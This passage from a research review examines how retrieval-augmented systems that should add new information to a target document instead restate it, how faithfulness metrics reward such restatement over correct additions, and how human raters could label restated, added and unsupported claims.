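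The effect depends on model size. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured it in seven models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. The table shows how much the score rose for a word from the added text.

| Added text | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| A false answer to the question | 9.69 | 2.30 |
| A true statement on a related subject | 7.06 | 3.90 |
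| A random word | 0.82 | 1.97 |

A target document most closely resembles the true statement, so its effect on the model may weaken as models grow. But an increase of 3.90 in a word's logit still multiplies its odds by about 49. It is also unclear whether the trend continues in today's leading models, which are far larger.

This has been shown to make language models repeat words. It may also make them repeat claims, but that is a conjecture. A sentence can repeat a word from the target article and still add information. For example, "Volder recalled an earlier model" repeats a name from the article but tells the reader something new.

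### The target's position and length

A system can put the target document before or after the retrieved passages. Some evidence suggests that position affects the output, but the effect seems small in recent models. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, with one article in favour of abortion rights, one against and one neutral. The model wrote a neutral overview for every possible order of the articles in each set.

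The overviews resembled an article slightly more when that article came first. BERTScore, which compares words by their embeddings, was on average 0.021 to 0.038 higher for the first article, on a scale that normally runs up to 1. Position accounted for only 4% to 7% of the variation in the scores. It had no reliable effect on a measure of shared wording or a measure of entailment, so there is no clear evidence that the overviews took more claims from the first article.

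In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models still miss information in the middle of a long prompt. They gave each model 20 documents, one of which contained the answer to a question, and moved that document between five positions. In English, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions was 6.8 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 2.1 points for GPT-5.2. Position made almost no difference for models that reason at length before answering.

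The effect of a passage's position can also be hard to separate from the effect of its relevance. In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), models relied most on the first passages when the system sorted them by relevance and told the models so in the prompt. When the system shuffled the passages, the models relied on all positions about equally. The target document may be the most relevant text in an enrichment prompt, since the request is about it. If so, a model might rely on it wherever it appears, though this is conjecture.

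Another conjecture is that a model repeats an article more when the article is longer. In a prompt with an 800-word article and five 100-word passages, the article makes up 62% of the source text. If the model drew on every word equally, most of its output would come from the article. Ma controlled for length by matching the articles in each set, so that experiment cannot test the conjecture. A direct test would shorten the article while keeping the passages the same.

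Choosing the content before writing can reduce uneven use of the sources. *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries* (2025) tested a system that selects a varied set of key points and then writes from them. With Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, the summaries covered the source documents better and depended less on each document's position in the prompt, without becoming noticeably longer. In an enrichment task, the system could also discard key points that the target document already makes, but the experiment had no target document.

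### Instructions that a summary satisfies

A request such as "Tell the reader more about this article" does not make clear that a summary would be a failure. Such vague wording is a plausible cause of restatement, but nobody appears to have tested this by comparing vague requests with explicit requests for new information.

The closest test is the second part of Yang and colleagues' study. They wrote a more demanding prompt for Gemma 3 and compared it with the standard review prompt on 600 papers. The new prompt stressed the importance of the research problem, the fit between claims and evidence, and alternative explanations.

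| Measure | Human | Standard prompt | Demanding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weaknesses about concepts, contribution or significance | 0.446 | 0.377 | 0.406 |
| Depth of argument, from 1 to 5 | 1.583 | 1.766 | 2.961 |
| Share of questions that guide a revision | 0.437 | 0.364 | 0.307 |

The new prompt closed about two fifths of the gap between what Gemma's criticisms and humans' criticisms were about. Its largest effect was on how elaborately Gemma argued, which was already above the human level. Gemma's questions also became less useful for guiding revision. Gemma assigned the labels behind these figures, and it agreed only moderately with human labels. The prompt did not ask for facts from outside the paper, so the result is at most a warning that a more demanding instruction can change an output's form more than its content.

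Another approach is to request a format that has no place for a summary. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), the three models had to write up to five criticisms per paper, each with a main claim and supporting evidence. The evidence could come from the paper or from external references, and the models could search the web. A model can still write a weak criticism in this format.

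Adding content was already difficult before RAG. Text simplification usually means expressing the same content in easier words, but elaborative simplification also adds explanations that the original lacks. Lay versions of medical abstracts often need such explanations. For example, an abstract may mention an enzyme without explaining what an enzyme is, because its intended readers know. The writer of a lay version has to get that explanation from somewhere else, while the rest of the task is rewriting existing sentences.

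One way to prompt for such additions is to list the questions the original leaves open and then answer them. For the Eastmere article, one question might be "How far do these buses travel in winter?" The article doesn't contain the answer, so a summary of it wouldn't answer the question. The model still needs a passage that does, and it has to use it.

### Passages that the model does not use

Models sometimes fail to use a passage even when it contains the answer. Pandey (2026) tested this in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* on four models with 360 million to 7 billion parameters, all compressed to 4 bits per parameter. For 756 questions from two standard sets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, a collection of 500,000 Wikipedia passages included one with the answer's wording, and Pandey placed that passage first in the prompt.

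Pandey first asked each model the questions without any passages, to find out which ones it could already answer. The table shows the percentage of answers that then matched the expected wording exactly.

| Questions and passages | 360M | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, ordinary search | 0.0 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 8.0 |
| Unknown, answer guaranteed | 0.0 | 10.0 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Known, ordinary search | 0.0 | 36.0 | 46.4 | 48.8 |
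| Known, answer guaranteed | 0.0 | 43.0 | 54.4 | 58.4 |

Even with the answer in the prompt, the models failed on 85% to 100% of the questions that they could not answer without a passage. Adding passages also caused the models to fail on some questions that they had answered correctly without them, although the smallest model had answered only 11 correctly. Pandey sorted 2,588 failures with passages guaranteed to contain the answer. In 61% to 100% of these failures, depending on the model, the output had no meaningful overlap with the passage. The 7B model declined to answer in 24% of its failures.

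Allowing the model to ignore the passages barely changed its accuracy. In a separate test of the 3B model on 200 questions with ordinary search, accuracy was 12.0% when the model was instructed to answer from the passages and 12.5% when it was allowed to ignore them if they didn't help. Without any passages, accuracy was 19.5%.

Part of the failure probably comes from the test. Exact matching rejects correct answers that appear inside longer sentences, and a looser standard would raise the 7B model's score from 14.6% to about 21%. Some passages may also mention the answer without making clear that it answers the question. Small models did much better in Ross and colleagues' experiment, where an LLM judge scored the answers and every document was known to be sufficient, so they can use the documents they are given under favourable conditions.

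Longer outputs leave more room for omission, and the long reports in Ju and colleagues' study left out much of what the passages contained. Models can thus leave relevant passages unused, but neither Pandey nor Ju and colleagues gave the model a target document that it could restate instead. When Pandey's models did not use a passage, they often wrote something false, such as that the Jutland Peninsula is a large body of water. In an enrichment task, a model that did not use the report of Volder's recall would still have the Eastmere article in its prompt, and could fill its answer with accurate statements about the council's vote.

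## How restatement and hallucination are related

To find hallucinations, an evaluator compares an output's claims with the text in the prompt. A restated claim passes this check because the target document, which is in the prompt, supports it. A system can therefore hallucinate less by restating more. Several studies have found that outputs with more copied text contain fewer unsupported claims, which suggests that the two failures trade off. But none of those studies used an enrichment task, and copying a text's wording differs from repeating what the reader already knows.

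### What faithfulness rewards

If an output contains $n$ atomic claims and the supplied text supports $n_{\text{sup}}$ of them, its faithfulness is

$$F=\frac{n_{\text{sup}}}{n}$$

In the Eastmere example, output A scores 1.0 for faithfulness, and output B scores 0.9 because it makes an unsupported claim about a government refund. The formula gives the same credit for repeating the vote tally as for reporting Volder's recall. A developer who compared the systems on faithfulness alone would choose the one that produced output A, which adds no information.

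Only claims that are absent from the target document can lower the score. Let $s$ be the share of claims that are absent from it, and $e$ the share of those that no supplied text supports. Then

$$F=1-s\,e$$

For output A, $s$ is 0, so $F$ is 1. For output B, $s$ is 0.6 and $e$ is 1/6, so $F$ is 0.9. An inaccurate restatement, such as "the council voted 8 to 4", counts as an absent and unsupported claim. A developer can raise $F$ by lowering either $s$ or $e$. Deleting the refund claim from output B would raise $F$ to 1, but so would deleting all six new claims, including the three useful ones.

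Developers can also use a hallucination detector to choose between finished outputs. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 17,790 responses that six models wrote from supplied texts. Annotators marked each hallucinated passage, and the researchers trained a detector on these labels. The detector then chose between responses by Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B to the same request. Of the responses chosen at random, 52.4% contained a hallucination. Choosing the response with fewer detected hallucinations cut this to 41.1%, and accepting only responses with none detected cut it to 19.3%, although only 328 of the 450 requests had such a response.

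The experiment did not measure how much information the chosen responses contained. Longer responses had more hallucinations on average, so this kind of selection probably favours short ones. In an enrichment task, it could also favour a plain summary of the article.

*A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same concern about length limits, which cut one model's rate of unfaithful summaries from 9.0% to 5.6%. Shorter summaries have less room for error. Another model, ALLaM, still preserved about 80% of the source's claims under the limit, so shorter summaries did not have to lose much content. But that figure measures how well a summary covers its source, and in an enrichment task such coverage would be restatement.

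### Correct additions counted as hallucinations

Faithfulness also depends on which texts the evaluator checks the claims against. The table shows the scores for three choices, assuming no retrieved passage repeats the Eastmere article.

| Texts used for checking | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Article and retrieved passages | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Article only | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Retrieved passages only | 0.0 | 0.5 |

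If the evaluator checks only against the article, every correct addition counts as a hallucination. In the formula, $e$ becomes 1 and $F$ becomes $1-s$, which is the share of restated claims. Tuning a system on this score would train it to summarise. Checking only against the retrieved passages instead penalises the claims that connect new material to the article.

The article-only check is an easy mistake to make with tools from summarisation research, where the source document is normally the only legitimate source. Plain-language summaries show the problem, because they often need explanations that the original lacks. August, Lo and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Audience*, had GPT-3 write two simplified versions of ten research papers, each in six parts, which made 120 short texts. One of the researchers labelled 22 of these as containing hallucinated content. Nine added incorrect information,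 five reversed a finding, and three added correct information. (These come to 17, and the paper does not explain the other five.)

One of the correct additions explained that pain is useful because it helps people avoid getting hurt again. The original paper did not discuss this, but a reader new to the subject might need it. Under the definition used here, the explanation is still a hallucination, because GPT-3 was given no text that supported it. It would count as added information if the system had retrieved a source for it. Three cases, all labelled by one person, are too few to show how common such additions are.

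*PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025) examines 200 plain-language summaries of medical reviews, each written by the review's own authors. Annotators classed 1,213 of the 2,740 sentences as added explanation, and 66% of those had no counterpart in the review's abstract. An evaluator who checked only against the abstract would therefore reject about 29% of all sentences, even though You and Guo assume that the summaries are factual. Many of the additions probably come from the full review, since 512 of the explanatory sentences concern its methods or results. The annotators agreed only moderately on which sentences were explanations.

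You and Guo address this problem by sorting sentences into simplifications and explanations before checking them. Their software checks simplifications against the abstract, and explanations against both the abstract and passages from medical reference works. It measured factual accuracy better than the existing metrics they tested. The equivalent for an enrichment task is to check the output against both the target document and the retrieved passages.

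Some claims are true even though no supplied text supports them. RAGTruth labels unsupported claims as hallucinations but adds a tag to those that may be true, such as the name of a local officer whom the supplied text does not mention. The tag covers 1,928 of the 14,289 hallucinations, including 846 of the 2,927 (29%) in question answering. Niu and colleagues kept the hallucination label because models often get such details wrong. A later search could find sources for some of the tagged claims, but the tag alone does not establish that they are true.

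### More copying, fewer hallucinations

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, used the RAGTruth responses to 839 questions to compare copying with hallucination. They measured copying in two ways:

$$\kappa=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{f}|f| \qquad\qquad \delta=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{f}|f|^2$$

Here $|A|$ is the length of the answer, and each $f$ is a run of words copied from the supplied text. Suppose a 20-word answer contains one copied run of 12 words and another of 4. Then κ is 0.8, because 16 of the 20 words are copied, and δ is (144 + 16)/20, or 8. If the same 16 words came in four runs of 4, κ would still be 0.8, but δ would fall to 3.2.

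Long and colleagues plot results for six models and show that those that copied more had fewer hallucinations per hundred words. They don't give a correlation, and the models also differ in other ways, such as size. Their next experiment is better evidence because it changed the prompt and kept the model the same. One prompt had the model build its answer by selecting and ordering sentences from the supplied text. Across three sets of questions, DeepSeek-V3's average faithfulness was 91.0 out of 100 with this prompt and 74.6 with one that asked for citations. A less strict prompt, under which the model revised its answer until it copied enough, scored 88.9 and produced more fluent text.

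Long and colleagues then trained small models to prefer answers that copied more from the supplied text, using only 365 questions with their texts. They tested the models on questions where the supplied text contained deliberate falsehoods and the expected answer followed the text. The trained Llama 3 8B gave the expected answer 92.8% of the time, against 80.2% for the best alternative, which used 18,000 training examples. The training therefore made the model rely more on its prompt. An enrichment prompt contains both the target document and the retrieved passages, and the experiment does not show which of these the model would copy more from.

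*BLooP* (Iyer and Caragea, 2026) increases copying without any training. It adds a constant bonus to the logit of any token that would complete a pair of neighbouring tokens found in the source. The bonus is 3 for Llama 3.1 8B, which multiplies the token's odds against tokens without the bonus by about 20. Human raters found the resulting summaries more faithful and no less readable. In an enrichment task, a system could apply the bonus only to pairs from the retrieved passages, but Iyer and Caragea tested only summarisation.

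The human ratings matter because a text can score well on automatic measures of accuracy just by copying wording. August and colleagues tried two such measures on their plain-language texts. Neither score differed significantly between texts with and without hallucinations, and both were higher for wording close to the original. Long and colleagues' faithfulness figures also come from automatic measures, so part of the gain they report may come from how they measured faithfulness.

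### The trade-off in summaries and search engines

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) had earlier asked, in *Faithful or Extractive?*, whether methods for making summaries more faithful worked only by making them copy more. In one test, models wrote a headline from the first sentence of a news article. The researchers sorted the training examples into four groups by how much the headline copied, and trained a separate model on each group. Three people then judged whether each model's headlines for 200 articles were faithful.

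| Model | Words copied from the article (%) | Judgements of "faithful" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the least copying | 50.3 | 71.8 |
| Trained on the second group | 60.6 | 79.5 |
| Trained on the third group | 73.6 | 86.7 |
| Trained on the most copying | 86.9 | 89.2 |
| Standard model, trained on all examples | 76.1 | 83.3 |
| Selector | 64.6 | 84.2 |

The four groups trace a curve showing how much faithfulness a model can gain just by copying more. Two published methods were more faithful than the standard model, but they also copied more, and they were not consistently more faithful than the curve predicts for that amount of copying. The selector did better. For each article, it considered the four models' headlines that a trained checker judged faithful and picked the one that copied least. Its headlines copied less than the standard model's and were slightly more faithful. When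 human judgements replaced the checker, the chosen headlines were 98.0% faithful, with 63.6% of their words copied. The models therefore usually produced a good headline without heavy copying, and the difficulty was in recognising it.

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) found a similar tension in commercial products. They sent 1,450 queries to four search engines that write answers with citations, and 34 people rated the answers. BLEU, in the last column, measures how many word sequences an answer shares with the text it cites.

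| Search engine | Sentences fully supported by their citations (%) | Accurate citations (%) | Usefulness, from 1 to 5 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7 | 89.5 | 4.34 | 44.1 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6 | 72.0 | 4.48 | 30.0 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7 | 72.7 | 4.56 | 22.3 |
| YouChat | 11.1 | 63.6 | 4.62 | 28.6 |

Engines with more accurate citations seemed less useful (correlation −0.96), and those that copied more had more accurate citations (0.80). But each correlation is based on four engines, and the share of supported sentences is a closer measure of faithfulness than citation accuracy. Using the averages in the table, that share has a correlation of −0.53 with usefulness and 0.03 with copying. The −0.53 correlation depends on YouChat, since among the other three engines, those with more supported sentences were rated more useful. The audit therefore provides little evidence of a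 trade-off between faithfulness and usefulness.

In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) studied the same tension more systematically by varying how closely answers kept to their sources. For 480 queries, GPT-4 first wrote an answer made mostly of quotations. It then rewrote that answer as a paraphrase, as a concise version that could draw conclusions but not add claims, and as a version with extra information. The comparison also included a plain list of source excerpts, Google Gemini, and a version of GPT-4 that answered without sources and got its citations afterwards.

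Human raters found the freer answers more useful, but citations fully supported fewer of their sentences (43.4% for GPT-4 with citations added later and 15.0% for Gemini). Raters also took up to three times as long to check a sentence as they did for the quotations. Some of the loss in support came from the design, which told the models to add information without giving them new sources for it. An enrichment system can instead search for a source before it adds a claim.

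The concise version shows that an answer can reword its sources and still be supported by them. One query was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quotations contained each director's biography, so the reader had to work out the answer, while the concise version was "no", followed by the two nationalities. Across all the queries, the concise answers were about as useful as Gemini's and were far better supported.

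### Copied wording and repeated content

The copying in these studies concerns wording, whereas restatement concerns content. The Eastmere example shows how the two can come apart:

| Origin of the claim | Close to the original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Article (restatement) | "The council voted 7 to 4 to buy twelve electric buses." | "The decision was not unanimous." |
| Retrieved report (added information) | "Volder recalled an earlier model over battery faults." | "Battery problems once led Volder to call buses back." |

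All four sentences are faithful. A measure of copying distinguishes the left column from the right, but whether a sentence is a restatement depends on its row. For example, an output could copy every word from the report on Volder's recall without restating anything.

Ladhak et al. and Iyer and Caragea both studied summaries, which should take all their content from the texts they summarise. If the reader already had those texts, every faithful summary would be restatement, whether it copied 50% or 87% of its words. The results therefore show how wording affects accuracy when a system only restates content, but not what happens when it adds content.

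The queries in the studies by Long, Liu, Worledge and their colleagues did not include a document that the reader already had, so copying from the supplied passages could have told the reader something new. Copying might also add information in an enrichment task. But the copied text could still be irrelevant. Bing Chat, for example, responded to a question about whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society by copying statements about biological evolution. The citations were accurate, but the response did not address the question.

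The work on plain-language summaries comes closer to measuring restatement, because annotators compared each summary with a particular document and identified content that the document lacked. But the summaries were for people who had not read that document, so even a faithful simplification could give them new information.

### Whether the two failures have to trade off

The definitions allow an output to avoid both restatement and hallucination. An output made entirely of new claims has a faithfulness of 1.0 if the retrieved passages support them all. The two failures can also occur together. An output with nine claims from the Eastmere article and the invented refund would have a faithfulness of 0.9, the same as output B, but would add no information.

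A trade-off can still arise in practice if new claims keep failing at the same rate. If $e$ stays at 1/6, raising the share of new claims from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers faithfulness from 0.9 to 0.85. To keep faithfulness at 0.9, the system would have to reduce $e$ to 1/9.

Some results suggest that systems can reduce this rate. In Worledge and colleagues' study, the answers that GPT-4 developed from selected quotations had accurate citations 95% to 100% of the time, even when the wording differed greatly from the source. Choosing the evidence before writing may therefore keep new claims accurate. In an enrichment task, the system would also have to choose evidence that the target document lacks.

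A later experiment by August and colleagues comes closer to showing more added content with fewer errors. They asked GPT-3.5 to explain every detail of the original and supply any background the reader needed. The simplest versions averaged 1,005 words per paper, compared with 259 in the GPT-3 experiment. They found no factually incorrect texts, whereas GPT-3 had produced 14. The newer model may account for much of the improvement, and GPT-3.5 also worked on one sentence at a time. August and colleagues did not count how many claims were new, so the experiment does not show that restatement fell.

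Other changes improve one quality but worsen another. In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, Yuan and Zhang (2025) compared eight ways of prompting a model to reason before summarising, and three models trained to reason. The prompts often brought summaries closer to human-written examples but could make them less faithful. The reasoning models' summaries tended to be more faithful but less like the human-written examples. Letting those models reason for longer did not reliably help.

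The DRAGUN track involves a target document, and its reports rarely contradict the expected answers. But a report can also avoid contradictions by omitting those answers, so the low contradiction rate does not show that restatement and hallucination decreased together.

Better retrieval could plausibly reduce both restatement and hallucination, since a passage about Volder's recall gives the model something new to report accurately. Researchers could test this by keeping the article and the model the same, swapping passages that repeat the article for ones that add information, and counting the restated, added and unsupported claims in each output. None of the studies described here ran this experiment.

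## How human raters recognise restatement

Human raters can recognise restatement by checking each claim in an output against the target document, but evaluators rarely ask them to. No study appears to report how often raters found that an enrichment system had only summarised its target. In the closest studies, raters judged systems that add context to a social media post, a news source or a research paper, and most of the questions were about general quality.

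### What existing ratings cover

In *PeerCheck* (2026), people rated 160 reviews of 40 research papers. The reviews came from human reviewers, language models with a standard prompt, models with a revised prompt, and models with RAG. Human reviews scored highest overall and on faithfulness, but raters most often chose the revised-prompt reviews as the most specific. A specific review may still repeat details from the paper, so these ratings do not show how much a review restates.

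In *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025), professional readers gave a model's critiques of academic articles significantly lower scores than its abstracts. So raters notice when a model summarises a text better than it critiques one. But a low score does not show that a critique repeated the article, because the critique could have scored low for being wrong or vague.

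*Towards Content Transfer through Grounded Text Generation* (2019) studies systems that read a document and write an update to an existing text. Judges scored each update from 1 to 5 for non-redundancy. These scores probably measured repetition within the update rather than restatement of the existing text, because a related measure in the same paper divides the number of different words in an update by its total number of words. If so, an update could score 5 and still contain only what the existing text already covers.

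The closest figure to a restatement rate comes from peer review. In *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026) sorted the points in reviews by the source of their information. Of the points that originated with a model, 38.6% were explicit in the paper and 44.5% were generic to the field. Only 2.7% brought in outside knowledge, compared with 28.0% of human reviewers' points. However, GPT-4o decided which points in mixed human and AI reviews counted as the model's own, so these figures cannot replace human ratings. The models also worked from the paper, sometimes with a few human criticisms, but without retrieved passages.

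### Why one helpfulness score hides the failure

A rater might give both Eastmere outputs 3 out of 5 for helpfulness, marking down output A because it only repeats the article and output B because it invents a government refund. Despite the equal scores, the first system needs new material and the second needs better fact-checking.

*GitSearch* (Singh, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) used more than one score but still did not isolate restatement. Its system writes Community Notes, which add context to misleading posts on the social network X. Raters scored each note for factuality, completeness and helpfulness. In 69% of comparisons, they preferred the system's notes to human-written notes that X users had already rated helpful. A note that only repeated the post would presumably score badly for completeness, but so would a note that added one new fact but left out the rest of the background.

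Ratings of media background checks show how much readers' general preference can differ from what they feel they learned. A media background check is a short text about a news source, including details such as its owner, funding and record of accuracy. In *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, Schlichtkrull (2024) had 11 researchers compare pairs of GPT-4 answers to contentious questions. GPT-4 used the same retrieved document for both answers in a pair, but for one it also had a background check on the document's source.

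| Question to the rater | Answer with check | Answer without check | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer do you prefer? | 165 | 26 | 29 |
| Which gives a better understanding of the topic? | 69 | 56 | 95 |

Raters preferred the answers with checks by more than six to one, yet in 95 of the 220 comparisons they saw no difference in understanding. For sources that Schlichtkrull considered trustworthy, raters still preferred the answers with checks, but those answers no longer had an advantage in understanding. Schlichtkrull suggests that the checks gave readers confidence in the answer. That is a benefit, but someone who saw only the preferences might overestimate how much the checks taught readers about the topic. Neither question measured whether an answer repeated something the reader already had.

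### What the rater sees and judges

To sort an output's claims, a rater needs the target document, the retrieved passages and a description of what the reader wants to know. Evaluations often omit some of this to save time. *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* had crowd workers compare pairs of responses of about 250 words each. The researchers dropped two questions about accuracy because they would have required close comparison with the sources, and two about clarity because the data did not describe the user's need. Workers took an average of 25 minutes for 15 pairs, or 100 seconds per pair to read both responses and answer seven questions. Checking every claim against an 800-word article would take much longer.

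The evaluator must also choose whether raters judge whole outputs, sentences or claims. Labelling whole outputs is quickest, but an output with one new fact gets the same label as an output with ten.

Assessors in TREC's Novelty Track, which ran from 2002 to 2004, judged individual sentences. They read a set of documents on a topic in a fixed order and marked the relevant sentences, then marked which of those added something to what they had already read. An evaluator could adapt this design to an enrichment task by placing the target document first and the output second. However, marking relevance first would undercount restatement, because irrelevant sentences that repeat the target would drop out before the second step.

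A sentence can also mix old and new content, as in "The council voted 7 to 4 to buy from Volder, which once recalled a model over battery faults." Data from Zou and colleagues suggest that such mixtures are common. They gave models three to five criticisms from a human review and asked them to write a full review. GPT-4o then labelled each sentence by whether the human criticisms fully, partly or not at all implied its point. It labelled 69% to 86% of the sentences as partly implied, depending on which model wrote the review. A rater who had to call each of these sentences old or new would often mislabel part of its content.

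Splitting the text into atomic claims avoids most of this. *NovAScore* (2024), which proposes an automatic measure of novelty for news, instructs human annotators to read related articles in date order and judge whether each small unit of content is correct, whether it repeats an earlier unit in the same article, and whether it is new compared with the earlier articles. The annotators have to memorise everything they read, which becomes harder with each article. Raters in an enrichment task have an easier job because they can keep the one target document open.

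### A protocol with three questions

*ragR* (2026) describes software for building and assessing RAG systems in the programming language R, and its human evaluation is a model for part of a rating protocol. Two annotators worked independently from the same written definitions and used only the text they were given. They decided whether the retrieved text supported each statement in an answer, regardless of whether the statement was true in general, and separately rated the relevance of the whole answer. In an enrichment task, raters should first answer an additional question about the target document.

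The protocol below combines these elements with the three tests for a claim. Nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

1. *Preparation.* Someone other than the raters splits the output into atomic claims and removes the system's name. Each rater receives the target document, the claims and a sentence about what the reader wants to know.
2. *Presence.* "Does the document state this claim, or must the claim be true if the document is true?" The rater answers "stated", "implied" or "absent", and copies the words that justify either of the first two answers.
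3. *Support.* For each absent claim, the rater opens the retrieved passages. "Does any passage support this claim?" The rater answers yes or no and copies the supporting words. Personal knowledge does not count.
4. *Relevance.* For each supported claim, the rater answers yes or no to "Would this help the reader with the stated need?"

The raters decide whether a claim is already present before they see the passages, because a citation to another newspaper can make an old claim look new. Copying the relevant words takes time, but it shows the evaluator why two raters disagreed. For the claim that each bus costs about £750,000, one rater might copy the total price and the number of buses, while another might not think to divide them and answer "absent".

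Raters need a further rule for deciding when a source implies a claim. A workable rule is to count a claim as implied if it follows from the source using only arithmetic and the ordinary meaning of words, and to mark it absent if it depends on any other outside fact. For example, the Eastmere article calls the buses electric, which implies that they produce no exhaust fumes, but a claim about how much the city's air will improve is absent. Raters should also mark claims that repeat an earlier claim in the same output, so that a second mention of Volder's recall does not count as a second piece of added information.

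The evaluator can then report the share of restated claims, the number of added ones, and the share of outputs with no added claims at all. That last figure is the one missing from the published studies. (Assessors in the DRAGUN track instead compare reports with a list of expected answers.)

### Measuring agreement with kappa

If raters apply the same instructions and still disagree, the labels are unreliable. The percentage of matching labels overstates agreement, because raters who guess will sometimes match. Kappa corrects for this:

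$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed share of matching labels and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often raters use each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to three or more raters by counting matches between every pair. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same values for perfect and chance agreement, and can also account for how far apart two ratings are on a scale.

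Neither measure tests whether the labels are correct. Three raters who all overlook that the article implies a claim will agree perfectly.

### Labelling documents as new or covered

*Re:CAP* (Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant human labels of new and old content. Its method looks for useful documents that a working RAG system failed to retrieve. A language model lists the topics in the system's answer, writes questions about topics that seem to be missing, and searches again. An LLM judge then decides whether each document this search finds covers something new.

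To check the judge, Joshi and colleagues sampled 180 documents that it had marked as filling a gap, each from a different query. Half came from a research assistant system at JPMorgan Chase and half from a system that answers questions about news. Three JPMorgan employees who were not authors of the paper saw the query, the system's original answer and the document, without knowing the judge's verdict or which system the document came from. They labelled a document "new" if it added a substantive fact relevant to the query that the answer lacked, and "covered" if it did not. A new name, number, date, correction or clarification was enough. The majority label decided each case.

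Joshi and colleagues ran a second test, using the same labels, on 123 relevant documents from two public collections. Three ordinary searches had all missed these documents, even with 500 results each.

| Sample | Documents | Labelled new | Share new (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research assistant | 90 | 68 | 75.6 | 65.8–83.3 |
| News system | 90 | 65 | 72.2 | 62.2–80.4 |
| Both working systems | 180 | 133 | 73.9 | 67.0–79.8 |
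| Public collections | 123 | 97 | 78.9 | 71.5–86.2 |

For the public collections, kappa was 0.79, which can be calculated from the published counts. The annotators were unanimous on 110 documents and split two to one on 13. In a split, one of the three pairs of annotators still agrees, so $P_o$ is (110 + 13/3)/123, or 0.93. About 79% of labels were "new", so the probability that two annotators would agree by chance is 0.79² + 0.21², or 0.67. Kappa is then (0.93 − 0.67)/(1 − 0.67), or 0.79.

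These annotators judged retrieved documents rather than generated text. They counted a document with one new fact and twenty familiar ones as new, but a model could summarise that document and leave out the new fact. They also compared the documents with the system's own answer, whereas in an enrichment task the comparison would be with a document the reader already had.

The remaining 26.1% cannot serve as a restatement rate either. The documents in the public collections were already known to be relevant, but those from the working systems had no relevance labels. There was no category for irrelevant documents, so any from these systems would presumably have counted as covered. The sample also left out every document that the judge had rejected, so it cannot show how much new material the judge missed. The judge did miss new material in one document from the public collections. The original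 answer described how children fare with COVID-19, and the document added laboratory findings specific to children. The judge labelled the document redundant, but all three annotators labelled it new.

### Relevant context that does not help

Li, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2026) had people rate generated text in *ContextClaim*. Their system searches Wikipedia for the names in a claim, and a language model writes a summary of about 150 words to help decide whether anyone could check the claim against evidence. For example, one tweet says Phineas and Ferb could make a vaccine quickly, and the summary can explain that they are cartoon characters.

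Three trained annotators rated summaries for 40 tweets about COVID-19 on a scale from 1 (poor) to 3 (good). Each tweet had one summary by GPT-4o and one by Mistral 7B.

| Question | GPT-4o | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance: how directly does the summary refer to the people and events in the claim? | 2.93 | 2.88 |
| Clarity: does it give explicit cues about whether the claim is checkable? | 1.80 | 1.74 |
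| Usefulness: how confident is the annotator about this after reading it? | 1.62 | 1.58 |

The summaries were almost always on topic, but their usefulness fell between poor and acceptable. Restatement could explain this, since a summary that only repeated the tweet would refer very directly to its people and events. But so could a new and accurate biography that had no bearing on whether the claim was checkable. The annotators did not record which of these happened. An enrichment study that defined relevance the same way would score restatement highly, so the protocol above has raters judge relevance only after presence.

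Average kappa across the three questions was 0.32 for GPT-4o's summaries and 0.27 for Mistral's, far below the 0.79 in Joshi and colleagues' study. This may be because people agree more easily on whether a text contains a fact than on whether it is useful. Consistent with this, Krippendorff's alpha was also 0.79 in Singh and colleagues' work when people checked whether a model had correctly identified what a post or its existing notes lacked.

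But the comparison cannot prove it. The annotators, texts and instructions all differed, and a three-grade scale leaves more room for disagreement than a choice between two labels. Kappa can also be low when nearly all ratings are the same. If 93% of the relevance ratings were 3 and the rest were 2, which would give the average of 2.93, two raters would agree 87% of the time by chance. Actual agreement of 90% would then give a kappa of only 0.23. A fair test would have the same people answer both kinds of question about the same outputs.

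### Crowd workers and experts

*The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* indicates how well untrained raters agree. Its 420 crowd workers judged 1,352 pairs of responses, with five workers for each pair. They were asked questions such as which response explained things in more detail and which was better overall, but not which contained more that was new to the reader. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, averaged over the seven questions.

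| Judgements | Alpha |
|---|---|
| All pairs, all workers | 0.19 |
| All pairs, weakest workers removed | 0.41 |
| Single responses on a four-point scale, weakest workers removed | 0.21 |
| Pairs without a clear majority, crowd workers | −0.07 |
| Thirty of those pairs, three experts | 0.03 |

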